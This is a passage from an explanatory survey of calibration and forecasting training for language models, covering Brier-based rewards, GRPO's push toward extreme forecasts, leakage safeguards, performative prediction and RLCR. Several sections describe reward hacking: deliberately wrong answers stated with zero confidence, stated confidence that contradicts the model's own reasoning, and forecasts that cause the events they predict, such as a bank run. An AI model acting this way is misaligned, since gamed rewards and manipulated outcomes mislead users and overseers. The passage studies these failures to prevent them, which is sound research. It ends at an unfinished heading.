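Before training, the model nearly always gave confidence scores of 8 or more. Afterwards it used much more of the scale. Calibration became almost perfect on trivia and much better on medical questions, but did not improve on everyday reasoning. AUROC rose on all three.

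A probe, which is a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations, did about as well on the training task with less compute. It also reached an ECE of 0.02 on TriviaQA, with an AUROC of 0.82. But on MedQA its ECE was 0.21 and its AUROC only 0.55, so the advantage of training the model itself was clearest on unfamiliar questions. The improvement in ECE also varied between models. After the same training, Qwen-2.5-7B had an AUROC of 0.89 on TriviaQA but an ECE of 0.13, so its confidence scores ranked its answers well but were still noticeably miscalibrated.

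### ConfTuner: a Brier loss without reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, the model writes one confidence number at a time, and the update depends on the reward for that number. But a language model already computes a probability for every number it could write next. Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ConfTuner*, used these probabilities to calculate the average squared error directly. Their loss, which they call the tokenized Brier score, is

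L = Σᵢ wᵢ (z − i/N)²,

where wᵢ is the model's probability of writing the confidence i, z is the correctness label, and N is the top of the scale. On a percentage scale, i runs from 0 to 100. The probabilities of the allowed numbers are first rescaled to add up to 1.

Suppose an answer is wrong, and the model has a 70% chance of stating 90% confidence and a 30% chance of stating 50%. The loss is 0.7 × 0.81 + 0.3 × 0.25 = 0.642. Always stating 50% would reduce the loss to 0.25, and always stating 0% would reduce it to zero. Ordinary gradient descent can shift the probabilities this way without sampling any confidence numbers. For a fixed answer and a one-token confidence, the loss equals the average penalty that reinforcement learning with a Brier reward would estimate from samples. Unlike imitation, it also penalizes a near miss less than a large error.

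Li and colleagues prove that if an answer has probability p of being right, the expected loss is lowest when the model puts all its probability on the available number closest to p. If p is 0.667, for example, the model should always write 67%. The proof follows from the algebra for the ordinary Brier score, in which stating a confidence of i/N has an expected squared error of p(1 − p) + (i/N − p)². This error is smallest for the i/N nearest to p. The loss averages these errors, weighted by the model's probability for each number, so it is lowest when the smallest error has all the weight.

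A model earns the best average Brier score by stating the share of right answers among those that look alike to it. The training data therefore needs only a label of 1 or 0 for each answer, not the probability p that the answer is right. This removes the need for the 100 responses per question that SaySelf uses.

The researchers trained three models on HotpotQA, and found that 2,000 questions with one response each were enough. Training took about four minutes on four GPUs. These are the averages over HotpotQA and four other tests:

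| Model | ECE | AUROC | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.28 → 0.11 | 0.59 → 0.67 | 59.8% → 57.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.38 → 0.29 | 0.62 → 0.69 | 56.7% → 56.1% |
| Ministral-8B | 0.44 → 0.19 | 0.52 → 0.68 | 53.9% → 53.3% |

The theorem describes the best possible outcome, and training can fall well short of it. Qwen still had an ECE of 0.42 on HotpotQA, the dataset it was trained on. Its accuracy there was 29%, so its stated confidence averaged roughly 70%.

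Li and colleagues also retrained SaySelf on the same Llama model and measured ECE in the usual way, with grouping. Average ECE fell only from 0.28 to 0.25, and AUROC stayed at 0.59. That AUROC is much weaker than the original results, though a rival team may not have found the best settings for SaySelf.

ConfTuner needs only answers and correctness labels, so it can also train one model to rate how likely another model's answers are to be correct. A Llama model trained on GPT-4o's answers had an average ECE of 0.10 when rating them, compared with 0.16 for GPT-4o's own stated confidence.

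Training with *ConfTuner* can also make the final confidence of models that reason at length disagree with their reasoning. Its loss applies only to the final number, but these models sometimes mention a confidence earlier, in their reasoning. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) reports a test with Qwen3-14B in which 22% of responses contained such an earlier number after ConfTuner training. In 28% of those responses, the two numbers differed by more than 20 points, compared with 0.5% for the original model. In a typical case, the reasoning settled on around 60% and the model then stated 20%. The final number may still be better calibrated, but the reasoning no longer explains it.

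### Whether the answer can change

The methods differ in which part of the response they train and in how many labels they need:

| Method | What the training signal acts on | What it needs | Can the answer change? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lin and colleagues | The confidence | Accuracy on 100 answers per question type | No, the original model's answers are kept |
| Xu and colleagues, imitation | The answer, explanation and confidence | 100 responses per question, a reference answer and GPT-4's explanation | Yes |
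| Xu and colleagues, Brier reward | The whole response | One correctness label per response | Yes |
| Bani-Harouni and colleagues | The confidence | One correctness label per answer | Only as a side effect |
| Li and colleagues | The probabilities of the confidence numbers | One correctness label per answer | Only as a side effect |

The side effects seem to be small. Accuracy barely changed on TriviaQA in the betting experiments, and fell by 0.6 to 2.3 points on average with ConfTuner.

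None of the scoring-rule methods gives the model a separate reward for being right. This does little harm if the answers are fixed, but SaySelf's reward applies to the answer as well. A model that reports its confidence honestly gets an average reward of 1 − 2p(1 − p), where p is its chance of being right. If p is 30%, the average is 0.58. The model could instead get the full reward of 1 by giving a nonsense answer with a confidence of 0, a loophole that Shuford and colleagues noticed in exams. Even raising p from 30% to 50% would lower the average reward, to 0.50.

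Xu and colleagues saw no collapse in accuracy, which fell by about one point on HotpotQA during reinforcement learning and rose slightly on average over the six tests. Accuracy may have held up because training was short and started from a model that had just learned to copy right answers. Damani and colleagues warn that both SaySelf and Rewarding Doubt could teach models, especially larger ones, to give deliberately wrong answers with zero confidence. The warning is less convincing for Rewarding Doubt, which never rewards the model for its choice of answer. Tan and colleagues likewise say that a model can game the Brier or logarithmic score when that score is the only reward and the model also chooses the answer.

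Keeping the answers fixed avoids this problem, but then the training can't improve the answers. Training both answers and confidence at once requires a reward that also includes a term for correctness, which RLCR added in July 2025.

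## Training forecasters on events that have resolved, 2025 to 2026

A model that forecasts a given event, such as whether a central bank will cut interest rates by June, reports only a probability, which is scored against what happens. The Brier score can be the whole reward because the model doesn't choose an answer, so it can't lower its penalty by choosing a wrong one on purpose.

The loophole returns when the model must name the outcome itself, such as who will win an election. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future* (2025) trained Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters on such open-ended questions. Rewarding only accuracy hurt calibration, and rewarding only the Brier score made the models explore too little, so the paper's reward combines the two.

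To train forecasters, most researchers use events that happened after the model's training data ends. The outcomes are already on record, but the model hasn't seen them. Waiting for real future events would delay feedback by weeks or more, according to *OpenForecaster*, a post on the forum LessWrong.

### Keeping the outcome out of the evidence

Training on resolved events only works if the outcome stays hidden from the model. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of leak. The model may have seen the outcome in its original training data, or the evidence it receives may contain information from after the forecast date. Developers can prevent the first by choosing recent enough events. The second is harder to prevent, because a forecaster needs news, and search engines sometimes give an article the wrong date or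 return a page updated after the forecast date.

One solution is to rebuild the internet as it was before the event resolved. *We should be scaling RL on forecasting*, another LessWrong post, describes a "cached internet" in which the model searches old Wikipedia revisions and a news archive. Its requests for web pages go through the Wayback Machine, but the model isn't told this. Levy (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, likewise gave models of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters a tool for reading Wikipedia revisions. FutureSearch, which tests forecasting agents on past questions, blocks later documents on its own servers, regardless of what the agent requests. It found that systems rank similarly on past and live questions, which is some evidence that leaks aren't determining the results.

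### A small model trained on Polymarket questions

In May 2025, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues posted the first detailed study with a pure Brier reward, *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*. They started with a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, and 10,000 yes-or-no questions from Polymarket, a market where people trade shares that pay $1 if an event happens. For each question, they picked a random date between its opening and its scheduled close, and gave the model news headlines from before that date. The model wrote its reasoning and a probability p. Its reward was the negative Brier score, −(p − y)², where y is the outcome. A response with no readable probability got −1, the worst possible reward.

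In a second set of runs, the researchers added 100,000 questions that a language model had generated from news articles. The model being trained saw each question only once, in chronological order. When they repeated questions, it overfitted severely, in effect memorising what had happened.

The researchers took more care with the 1,265 test questions. Every forecast date came after the last training question had resolved, so nothing learned in training could reveal a test outcome. They also kept only questions whose scheduled closing date had passed. Otherwise, a question like "Will X happen before July?" could enter the test set in May only if X had already happened, and the set would contain too many questions about events that had happened. Finally, they used OpenAI's o3 to flag headlines that contained information from after the forecast date, and dropped the questions with those headlines.

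| Forecaster | Brier score | ECE |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The 14B model before training | 0.215 | 0.089 |
| After training with ReMax, seven forecasts combined | 0.190 | 0.062 |
| After training with GRPO, no division by the standard deviation | 0.192 | 0.054 |
| OpenAI's o1 | 0.202 | 0.093 |
| Polymarket price at the same moment | 0.151 | 0.043 |

ReMax, a method related to GRPO, subtracts a baseline from each reward but doesn't divide by the standard deviation. A model trained with it on only the 10,000 Polymarket questions reached a Brier score of 0.199 without combining forecasts. The 0.190 result involved both adding generated questions and combining seven forecasts, so the difference doesn't show how much the generated questions helped.

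The ReMax model beat o1, which was probably at least ten times larger, by only about 0.01, and closed roughly two fifths of the gap between the untrained model and the market. Turtel and colleagues also simulated buying or selling one share on every question, at the last quoted price plus one cent. The ReMax model made $52 on stakes of $433, and o1 made $39. Nearly all of the ReMax model's profit came from questions that the market priced between 40% and 60%. On questions where the market was confident, its bets did no better than chance. The profit also depends on trading at the last quoted price, which a real trader might not have got.

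### Why GRPO pushes forecasts to 0 and 1

Standard GRPO did much worse in this study. Without any safeguards, 39.3% of its forecasts were below 10% or above 90%, and many were exactly 0 or 1. One question was whether Donald Trump would say "Ukraine" at least 20 times at a press event. The model's output described the chance as "extremely low, almost zero" and gave a forecast of 0.000. When the researchers removed GRPO's division by the standard deviation, only 7.9% of forecasts were below 10% or above 90%.

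The division does harm because all the forecasts in a group share one outcome. Suppose an event has a 70% chance of happening, and half of the group forecasts 0.8 while the other half forecasts 0.9:

| | Event happens (70%) | It doesn't (30%) | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Brier penalty for 0.8 | 0.04 | 0.64 | 0.22 |
| Brier penalty for 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.25 |
| Advantage of 0.9, without division | +0.015 | −0.085 | −0.015 |
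| Advantage of 0.9, with division | +1 | −1 | +0.4 |

Without division by the standard deviation, 0.9 has a negative advantage on average, as it should, because 0.8 is closer to the true probability. The forecast of 0.9 scores better more often, but when it scores worse, the gap is much larger. Dividing by the standard deviation makes all these gaps the same size, so only how often each forecast scores better matters, and the update makes 0.9 more likely.

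Bereket and Leskovec derive the general version. Let r(q, 1) and r(q, 0) be the rewards for forecasting q if the event does or doesn't happen, μ₁ and μ₀ the group's average rewards in the two cases, and σ₁ and σ₀ the standard deviations. In a large group, the average advantage of forecasting q is approximately

p · (r(q, 1) − μ₁)/σ₁ + (1 − p) · (r(q, 0) − μ₀)/σ₀.

If the two standard deviations were equal, they would only rescale the advantage, and a proper scoring rule would still make q = p the best forecast. If they differ, the division changes the weights on the two outcomes. The model then learns as if the event's chance were

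p* = pσ₀ / (pσ₀ + (1 − p)σ₁).

Now suppose the group's forecasts lie close together around some value m. The Brier penalty is (1 − q)² if the event happens, which changes at a rate of 2(1 − q) as q changes, and q² if it doesn't, which changes at a rate of 2q. The standard deviations are proportional to these rates, so σ₀/σ₁ = m/(1 − m). Substituting this into the formula gives

p*/(1 − p*) = p/(1 − p) × m/(1 − m).

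GRPO pulls the model towards a target whose odds are the true odds multiplied by the odds the model already forecasts. If the true chance is 0.7 and the model already forecasts 0.7, the target is 0.84. Once the model forecasts 0.84, the target becomes 0.93, and after that 0.97. The target keeps rising towards 1 for any event with a true chance above 0.5, and falls towards 0 for any event below 0.5.

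The main experiments used a logarithmic reward and showed the expected pattern. The first trained a minimal model on 20 invented categories of questions, each with its own random chance of a yes. The model picked one of 99 probabilities for each category, and GRPO drove every forecast to 0.01 or 0.99, depending on whether the true chance was below or above 0.5. The second experiment used Qwen3-4B on the gene-perturbation task.

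| Training method | ECE, invented data | AUROC, invented data | ECE, gene data | AUROC, gene data |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GRPO | 0.239 | 0.75 | 0.292 | 0.69 |
| GRPO without the division | 0.002 | 0.82 | 0.036 | 0.72 |
| PPO | 0.005 | 0.82 | 0.038 | 0.72 |

Accuracy, which measures only whether a forecast is on the right side of 0.5, was almost the same for all three methods, so a developer who tracked only accuracy would have missed the problem.

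Bereket and Leskovec didn't train a model with a Brier reward, but a calculation in their appendix shows that GRPO overestimates the advantage of overconfident forecasts under that reward too. They suspect that the same is true of all strictly proper rules. The derivation above supports this for closely clustered forecasts. If G is the convex curve behind a scoring rule, the rewards for the two outcomes change with the forecast q at rates of (1 − q)G″(q) and −qG″(q), so σ₀/σ₁ is m/(1 − m) for any smooth rule. The Polymarket experiment did train with a Brier reward, and its GRPO forecasts went to the extremes.

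Without the division, the Polymarket model sometimes switched between English and Chinese or broke off mid-word. For the larger runs, Turtel and colleagues subtracted reward for non-English text, gibberish and missing explanations. These penalties depend only on the text around the forecast, so the model still gets the most reward by reporting its honest estimate. Some gibberish remained, and 13.1% of forecasts were below 10% or above 90%.

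### Larger models and other scoring rules

OpenAI has long since replaced o1, so beating it is little evidence of how trained forecasters compare today. Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events (Guest Post with Mantic)* (March 2026) gives a more recent comparison. Mantic, a forecasting company, trained the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b on about 10,000 questions, using a Brier reward and not dividing by the standard deviation. It also tried the logarithmic score but found training less stable, possibly because that score has no lower limit.

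Mantic tested the model on questions from a 2025 tournament run by Metaculus, a forecasting platform. The tournament uses a rescaled logarithmic score, which is 0 for always forecasting 50% and 100 for perfect foresight. Training raised the model's score from 38.6 to 45.8, slightly above Gemini 3 Pro, the best general-purpose model in the comparison. That increase means the typical probability (the geometric mean) that the model gave to what actually happened rose from about 65% to 69%.

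Much of the system's skill came from the support around the model rather than from training. Mantic's research agents gather evidence before the model sees a question. The model then describes several scenarios for when the event might occur, and a program calculates the final probability. Without this support, training added only 3 points, and the trained model never reached the untrained model's level with support.

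The test questions came from the second quarter of 2025, but the training questions ran from August 2024 to December 2025, so the model trained on news and outcomes from during and after the test period. Turtel and colleagues' rule about dates would have prevented this overlap. Some of the 7-point gain could come from it. Newer general-purpose models have since overtaken the ones this model narrowly beat.

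The choice of scoring rule seems to matter less than the division. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained gpt-oss-120b five times, changing only the rule. They used 7,076 questions for training and 965 for testing, and left out the division to preserve each rule's incentives. Two of the rules came from the beta family, which puts extra weight on a chosen range of decision thresholds. For farmers deciding whether to cover their crops against frost, Beta(2,8) gives more weight to those who act on a small chance of frost, and Beta(8,8) to those who act at around 50%.

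| Reward | Brier score | ECE | AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No training | 0.186 | 0.110 | 0.725 |
| Brier | 0.165 | 0.057 | 0.751 |
| Logarithmic | 0.165 | 0.043 | 0.741 |
| Spherical | 0.168 | 0.054 | 0.735 |
| Beta(2,8) | 0.168 | 0.045 | 0.737 |
| Beta(8,8) | 0.173 | 0.095 | 0.737 |

The events happened in 28.5% of the test questions, so forecasting 0.285 every time would score 0.204. The untrained model beat that by 0.018, and the Brier-trained model by 0.039, more than twice as much. (The scores aren't comparable with those on the Polymarket questions. As FutureSearch points out, a single system's Brier score says more about how hard the questions are than about the system.)

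Beta(8,8) did worst, probably because it hardly distinguishes between forecasts far from 0.5, and most of these events were unlikely. The gap between the Brier and logarithmic rewards is too small to support a firm conclusion. Each model in the table comes from a single training run, and when the researchers repeated the Brier and logarithmic runs with three random seeds, the small differences in overall performance changed with the seed. Across seeds, the Brier-trained model's forecasts consistently carried more information about the outcomes, while the log-trained model's forecasts varied less from one attempt to the next.

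### Training on live questions

Leaks are impossible if the event hasn't happened yet. Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *FutureWorld*, built a training environment around questions that resolve the next day, which makes the wait bearable. It runs on a daily cycle:

1. Programs collect about 2,000 candidate questions from 72 websites, then filter them and keep 500 that cover a balanced range of subjects. A typical one asks whether the highest temperature in Dallas will be 84–85°F on a given day.
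2. At 20:00, the model makes four attempts at each question. In each attempt it must search the web at least once before giving a probability, and the system stores everything it wrote.
3. At 20:30 the next day, the system looks up the outcomes and assigns each stored attempt its negative Brier score.
4. GRPO updates the model on the completed attempts. The update covers the model's search queries as well as its reasoning, so the model can also learn what to look for.

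On average, 35.65% of the questions had no retrievable outcome by the deadline, because a source was late or the event was postponed, and Han and colleagues discarded them. If that rate held throughout, eight days of training used only about 2,600 questions.

Three small models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, were trained over eight days, and the version saved after each day was tested on the same 500 new questions. Brier scores, expected calibration error (ECE) and accuracy all generally improved over the eight days. On a separate benchmark with multiple-choice and numerical questions, some of the trained models beat GPT-5.4 with web search on some days.

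Calibration improved under GRPO even though its standard form includes the division that biases forecasts. The short training run could explain this, because Bereket and Leskovec found that the bias is small while a model's forecasts are widely spread and grows as they converge. The models were also able to read prediction markets during their searches, so they may have learned partly to find and repeat the market's odds. Han and colleagues leave the effect of this access as an open question.

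### Less noisy rewards and protected reasoning

A single outcome is a poor guide to an event's probability. If an event has a 60% chance of happening, a forecast of 0.8 gets a better Brier score than the correct 0.6 whenever the event happens. The correct forecast is better only on average, scoring 0.24 against 0.28 (lower is better), so a model needs many training examples to learn it.

Singh, Reddy and Chopra (2026), in *Verifiable Rewards for Calibrated Probabilistic Forecasting*, studied this problem with American football. Their 7-billion-parameter model estimates the chance that the team with the ball will win, at any point in a game. Rewarding it according to who won made its calibration worse, so they replaced the result with the share of past games that teams had won from a similar situation. If that share is 0.6, a forecast of 0.6 now always scores better than one of 0.8. The new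 target also removes the cause of GRPO's bias, because there are no longer two possible outcomes with different standard deviations.

The second problem was the model's reasoning. Because every word of a response shares the credit for the final number, a muddled argument that happens to end in a lucky forecast becomes more likely too. Singh and colleagues found that training of this kind turned the reasoning incoherent. They tried two remedies:

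- **Direct prediction.** The model gives its forecast without any reasoning.
- **Gradient masking.** The model still reasons, but the update ignores those words and changes only the probabilities of the words that state the forecast. Bani-Harouni and colleagues protected answers in a similar way when they trained only the confidence.

With direct prediction, the model became as well calibrated as the betting market and better calibrated than a frontier model without special training. Masking preserved reasoning that actually led to the forecast. Such reasoning is valuable in itself because, until the outcome is known, readers may have nothing else to judge the forecast by.

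However, the frontier model and a simple table of past results both matched the trained model's Brier score. The trained model couldn't do better than the table because it was rewarded for reproducing the historical win rate, so it lost reward when it correctly adjusted a forecast for a quarterback's recent injury. The method also needs many comparable cases, which exist for football but not for a ceasefire or a court ruling.

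Developers still have to reward single outcomes for one-off events like these, and the results with gpt-oss-120b show that this can work. The model's responses almost always contained a readable forecast, even though the updates covered the reasoning. But readable forecasts don't show that the reasoning stayed sound, and the garbled text in the Polymarket experiment closely resembles the damage that Singh and colleagues describe.

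### Forecasts that change the event

So far the forecast has had no effect on the event. If people read it and react, honesty may no longer earn the best score. Suppose that after a forecast of q, the event has a chance of 0.3 + 0.6q. The only forecast that turns out to be accurate is q = 0.75, because 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.75 = 0.75. But the expected Brier penalty for forecasting q is

(0.3 + 0.6q)(1 − q)² + (0.7 − 0.6q)q² = 0.3 − 0.2q²,

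which keeps falling as q rises. The honest forecast has an expected penalty of 0.1875, while a forecast of 1 has only 0.10. By claiming certainty, the forecaster raises the event's chance to 0.9, and the gain in predictability outweighs the loss in accuracy.

Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, show that this is the normal case. They call a forecast a fixed point if it matches the event's probability once the forecast is out, and they treat fixed points as honest. For every strictly proper rule, the only fixed point sometimes isn't the report with the best expected score. If the relation between forecast and probability is drawn at random from a smooth family, the best report is almost never a fixed point unless it lies at the edge of the scale. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*,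 had already found that proper rules can reward experts for manipulating events.

The size of the distortion depends on how much the forecast influences the event. Under the Brier score, Oesterheld and colleagues' bound implies that the forecast with the best expected score differs from the resulting chance by at most half the slope of the chance as a function of the forecast. If the chance is 0.63 + 0.1q, where q is the forecast, the honest forecast is 0.70 and the one with the best expected score is 0.725. In their simulations, errors above 5 to 10 percentage points were common.

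In one example, a newspaper's AI forecasts the chance of a bank run, and readers withdraw their money if a run seems likely. The forecast equals the resulting chance of a run at three fixed points, 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9. Under the example's formula, the forecast with the lowest expected Brier penalty is 1, which leads to a run about 95% of the time. An AI that minimised this penalty would forecast a run with certainty and very probably cause one.

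For yes-or-no events, if the forecast's influence has a known limit, a different scoring rule can bring the best report arbitrarily close to a fixed point. In the first example, a rule built from the convex curve G(q) = e^(10q) lowers the best report from 1 to 0.90, and one built from e^(100q) lowers it to 0.765. But these rules almost ignore errors at low probabilities. Even the milder one penalises a small error near 1 about 22,000 times as heavily as the same error near 0, which would make it a very poor training reward. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, with more than two possible outcomes, no choice of rule can make their bounds arbitrarily small.

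Another approach is to make forecasts conditional on the decisions they may influence. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) gives the example of a forecast that Covid-19 cases will rise, which leads the government to impose social distancing, which in turn makes the forecast wrong. The forecaster can avoid this by giving two forecasts of case numbers, one with distancing and one without. If the forecasts affect cases only through the government's decision, both can be correct whatever the government does.

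Ordinary scoring rules still don't guarantee honest answers to the new question. Only the forecast for the policy that the government chooses gets a score, so a forecaster can exaggerate the danger of the other policy to steer the government towards the more predictable one. Boeken and colleagues prove a general impossibility result for such rules, then propose scoring an estimate of the gap between the forecast and the true chance. For example, if two independent outcomes y₁ and y₂ could be observed after the same forecast q, the product (q − y₁)(q − y₂) would on average equal the squared gap. This score doesn't reward the forecaster for making the event more predictable. But a particular election or bank run happens only once, so there is no second outcome to observe.

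Training on resolved events avoids the incentive to manipulate, because the outcome came before the forecast. The incentive could arise if a developer published a model's forecasts and then rewarded the model for the outcomes they had helped to cause. The result would depend largely on how the training treats those outcomes. Oesterheld and colleagues show that if each round of retraining takes the outcomes of the previous forecast as given, the model can settle on a fixed point. In the first example, a model that starts at 0.5 moves to 0.6, then 0.66, and eventually 0.75. In the bank example, the same process ends at 0.1 if the first forecast is below 0.6, and at 0.9 if it is above. Both final forecasts are honest, but the bank probably survives under one and probably fails under the other.

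## Adding the Brier score to the correctness reward, July 2025

Rewarding correct answers as well as good Brier scores can stop a model from answering wrongly on purpose to improve its Brier score. In July 2025, Damani and colleagues at MIT published Reinforcement Learning with Calibration Rewards (RLCR), which adds the negative Brier score to the ordinary correctness reward. They presented it at ICLR in 2026, and most later work builds on this version.

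### How the reward works

If z is the correctness label and q is the stated confidence, the reward is

R = z − (q − z)².

A right answer therefore earns 1 − (1 − q)², and a wrong one earns −q². At the two ends of the scale, this gives:

| | Stated confidence 0 | Stated confidence 1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Right answer | 0 | 1 |
| Wrong answer | 0 | −1 |

A right answer earns at least 0, and a wrong one at most 0. Damani and colleagues emphasise on their project page that this is why models don't lose accuracy.

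Now suppose the answer has probability p of being right. The correctness reward is worth p on average, and the expected Brier score is p(1 − p) + (q − p)², so

E[R] = p − p(1 − p) − (q − p)² = p² − (q − p)².

The honest report, q = p, has an expected reward of p². Any other report q lowers the expected reward by (q − p)². Because p² rises with p, the answer most likely to be right also has the highest expected reward.

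For example, suppose the model's best answer has a 60% chance of being right:

| What the model does | Expected reward, Brier score alone | Expected reward, RLCR |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gives the answer and states 0.6 | −0.24 | 0.36 |
| Gives the answer and states 0.9 | −0.33 | 0.27 |
| Gives deliberate nonsense and states 0 | 0 | 0 |

With the Brier score alone, a nonsense answer earns the highest reward. The correctness reward adds 0.6 to the first two rows and nothing to the third, so a nonsense answer then earns the lowest reward.

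RLCR still gives the model no reason to decline a question. "I don't know" counts as a wrong answer and earns at most 0, while an honest guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.01 on average. The model should therefore keep guessing and express its doubt in its stated confidence. In one of the paper's examples, the question is who won an oceanography award in 2018. The RLCR model made up a name, remarked that this person was not well known in the field, and stated 25% confidence. The model trained only for correctness gave a different wrong name with 100% confidence.

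The incentive to be right also depends on the stated confidence, q. The reward for a right answer is 2q higher than for a wrong one, a difference of 1.8 at a confidence of 0.9 but only 0.2 at 0.1. If the stated confidence matches the chance of success, raising that chance from 80% to 90% adds 0.17 to the expected reward, while raising it from 10% to 20% adds only 0.03. A plain correctness reward adds 0.1 in both cases. RLCR therefore gives relatively little reward for early progress on hard questions.

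### What the theorem does and doesn't guarantee

Damani and colleagues' main theorem has two parts:

- **Calibration.** For any answer, the expected reward is highest when the stated confidence equals the answer's chance of being right.
- **Correctness.** Among answers given with honest confidence, the expected reward is highest for the answer most likely to be right.

The second part needs to compare only honest reports because, by the first part, a dishonest report always has a lower expected reward than an honest report of the same answer. The best choice overall is therefore to give the most likely answer with its true probability.

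The theorem assumes that each answer has a fixed chance, p, of being right. This is a slightly odd way to describe a maths answer, which is either right or wrong once the model has written it. Damani and colleagues acknowledge this, and reply that a predictor with limited information or computing power can still be uncertain. Alternatively, p can be a frequency, as in Brier's version of the proof.

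The theorem identifies the behaviour with the highest expected reward, but training may not produce it. Even the answer most likely to be right may have only a small chance of being right. MIT EECS's statement that the proof "guarantees models that are both accurate and well-calibrated" is therefore too strong.

The result also holds for other scoring rules if their penalties are small enough relative to the correctness reward. The logarithmic score's penalty has no upper limit, so a deliberately wrong answer can be the best choice.

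### Training on missing evidence and maths problems

The RLCR model writes its response in four labelled parts: its reasoning, its answer, an analysis of what might be wrong, and a confidence between 0 and 1. It gets a separate format reward for including all four in the right order. The longer of the two prompts instructs the model to give specific doubts and other approaches that might lead to a different answer, but not to suggest corrections. Since the analysis comes after the answer, it can improve only the confidence.

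Damani and colleagues started from the base model Qwen2.5-7B and sampled 32 responses to each question. They used GRPO with a few changes. Most importantly, they removed the division by the standard deviation, following Turtel and colleagues' work on forecasting. They also left out the usual penalty for drifting from the original model and averaged the loss over the tokens in a training batch.

Here is how the reward would work for a group of four responses to one question, without the division:

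| Response | RLCR reward | Advantage under RLCR | Advantage under a correctness reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Right, confidence 0.9 | 0.99 | +0.77 | +0.50 |
| Right, confidence 0.5 | 0.75 | +0.53 | +0.50 |
| Wrong, confidence 0.2 | −0.04 | −0.26 | −0.50 |
| Wrong, confidence 0.9 | −0.81 | −1.03 | −0.50 |

The confident mistake now counts about four times as heavily as the doubtful one. With RLCR, the model can also learn from questions it always gets wrong. If all four answers were wrong, a correctness reward would score them equally and produce no update, but RLCR would still give higher rewards to the responses with lower confidence.

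Damani and colleagues trained separate models on two datasets. The first contains 20,000 HotpotQA questions. A third of them come with both of the paragraphs needed to answer, a third with one, and a third with neither. Irrelevant paragraphs bring the total to eight for each question, so the number of paragraphs doesn't indicate whether a needed one is missing.

An answer counts as right only if it matches the reference answer exactly. One example asks for the nationality of the actor Jacques Sernas, with the relevant evidence removed. The RLCR model inferred "French" from the films he had appeared in and stated a confidence of 0.4. The reference answer is "Lithuanian-born French", so the model's answer would fail an exact match. The model is learning to predict whether its answer will match the reference, which is sometimes a stricter test than whether the answer is right.

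The second dataset contains 15,000 problems from Big-Math, a large collection of maths questions. The researchers removed problems that a small Llama model solves more than 70% of the time. They also removed problems without numerical answers, because errors by the answer checker had made training unstable.

One pass through the HotpotQA questions required 640,000 responses. ConfTuner, which trains only the confidence, needed 2,000.

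### Results on HotpotQA

The main test uses 1,000 new HotpotQA questions with both relevant paragraphs present. The columns marked "other tests" give averages over six datasets not used in training.

| Method | Accuracy | Accuracy, other tests | AUROC | AUROC, other tests | Brier | Brier, other tests | ECE | ECE, other tests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Base model | 39.7% | 53.3% | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.41 | 0.53 | 0.40 |
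| Correctness reward only | 63.0% | 53.9% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.46 | 0.37 | 0.46 |
| The same, with a classifier (log loss) | 63.0% | 53.9% | 0.66 | 0.58 | 0.22 | 0.27 | 0.07 | 0.24 |
| The same, with a classifier (Brier loss) | 63.0% | 53.9% | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.22 | 0.32 | 0.09 | 0.33 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 56.2% | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.03 | 0.21 |

RLCR reduced ECE from 0.37 to 0.03 on HotpotQA and from 0.46 to 0.21 on the other tests. Its accuracy on HotpotQA was 0.9 points lower, which is within the margin of error of about three points.

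Most of the improvement in the HotpotQA Brier score came from correcting the overall level of confidence. A model that is right 62.1% of the time and always states a confidence of 0.621 would score 0.235, only a little worse than RLCR's 0.21. But RLCR did vary its confidence. On a test with paragraphs missing, as in training, its accuracy was 44.4% and its ECE was 0.08, so its confidence must have been lower there. Its AUROC on that test was 0.80, probably because missing evidence is an easily spotted reason for doubt.

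The average ECE of 0.21 on the other tests hides large differences:

| Test | Accuracy, correctness reward only | Accuracy, RLCR | ECE, correctness reward only | ECE, RLCR |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SimpleQA (obscure facts) | 12.4% | 12.1% | 0.88 | 0.34 |
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 62.2% | 60.8% | 0.38 | 0.06 |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday reasoning) | 90.8% | 91.3% | 0.09 | 0.30 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 39.5% | 41.5% | 0.60 | 0.16 |
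| MATH-500 (competition maths) | 38.6% | 45.4% | 0.61 | 0.19 |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 80.1% | 86.3% | 0.20 | 0.20 |

On CommonsenseQA, RLCR made calibration worse. Its ECE was 0.30 because its stated confidence was far too low. The model trained only for correctness is nearly always close to certain, and it was well calibrated on this test because it happened to be right 91% of the time. Damani and colleagues reasonably call that a coincidence, but RLCR's underconfidence is still a real error.

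These figures suggest that RLCR's confidence varied too little with the difficulty of unfamiliar questions. It probably averaged about 0.46 on SimpleQA, where 12% of answers were right, and about 0.61 on CommonsenseQA, where 91% were. RLCR's Brier score of 0.21 still shows some ability to adapt, since always stating 0.56, the average accuracy over the six tests, would give about 0.25. Stating each test's own accuracy would do better still, at 0.17, but nobody would know those accuracies in advance.

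Nearly all of RLCR's 2.3-point advantage in average accuracy on these tests comes from the two maths datasets. Training on HotpotQA for correctness alone reduced accuracy on MATH-500 from the base model's 46.8% to 38.6%, and RLCR mostly avoided this loss.

### Results on maths

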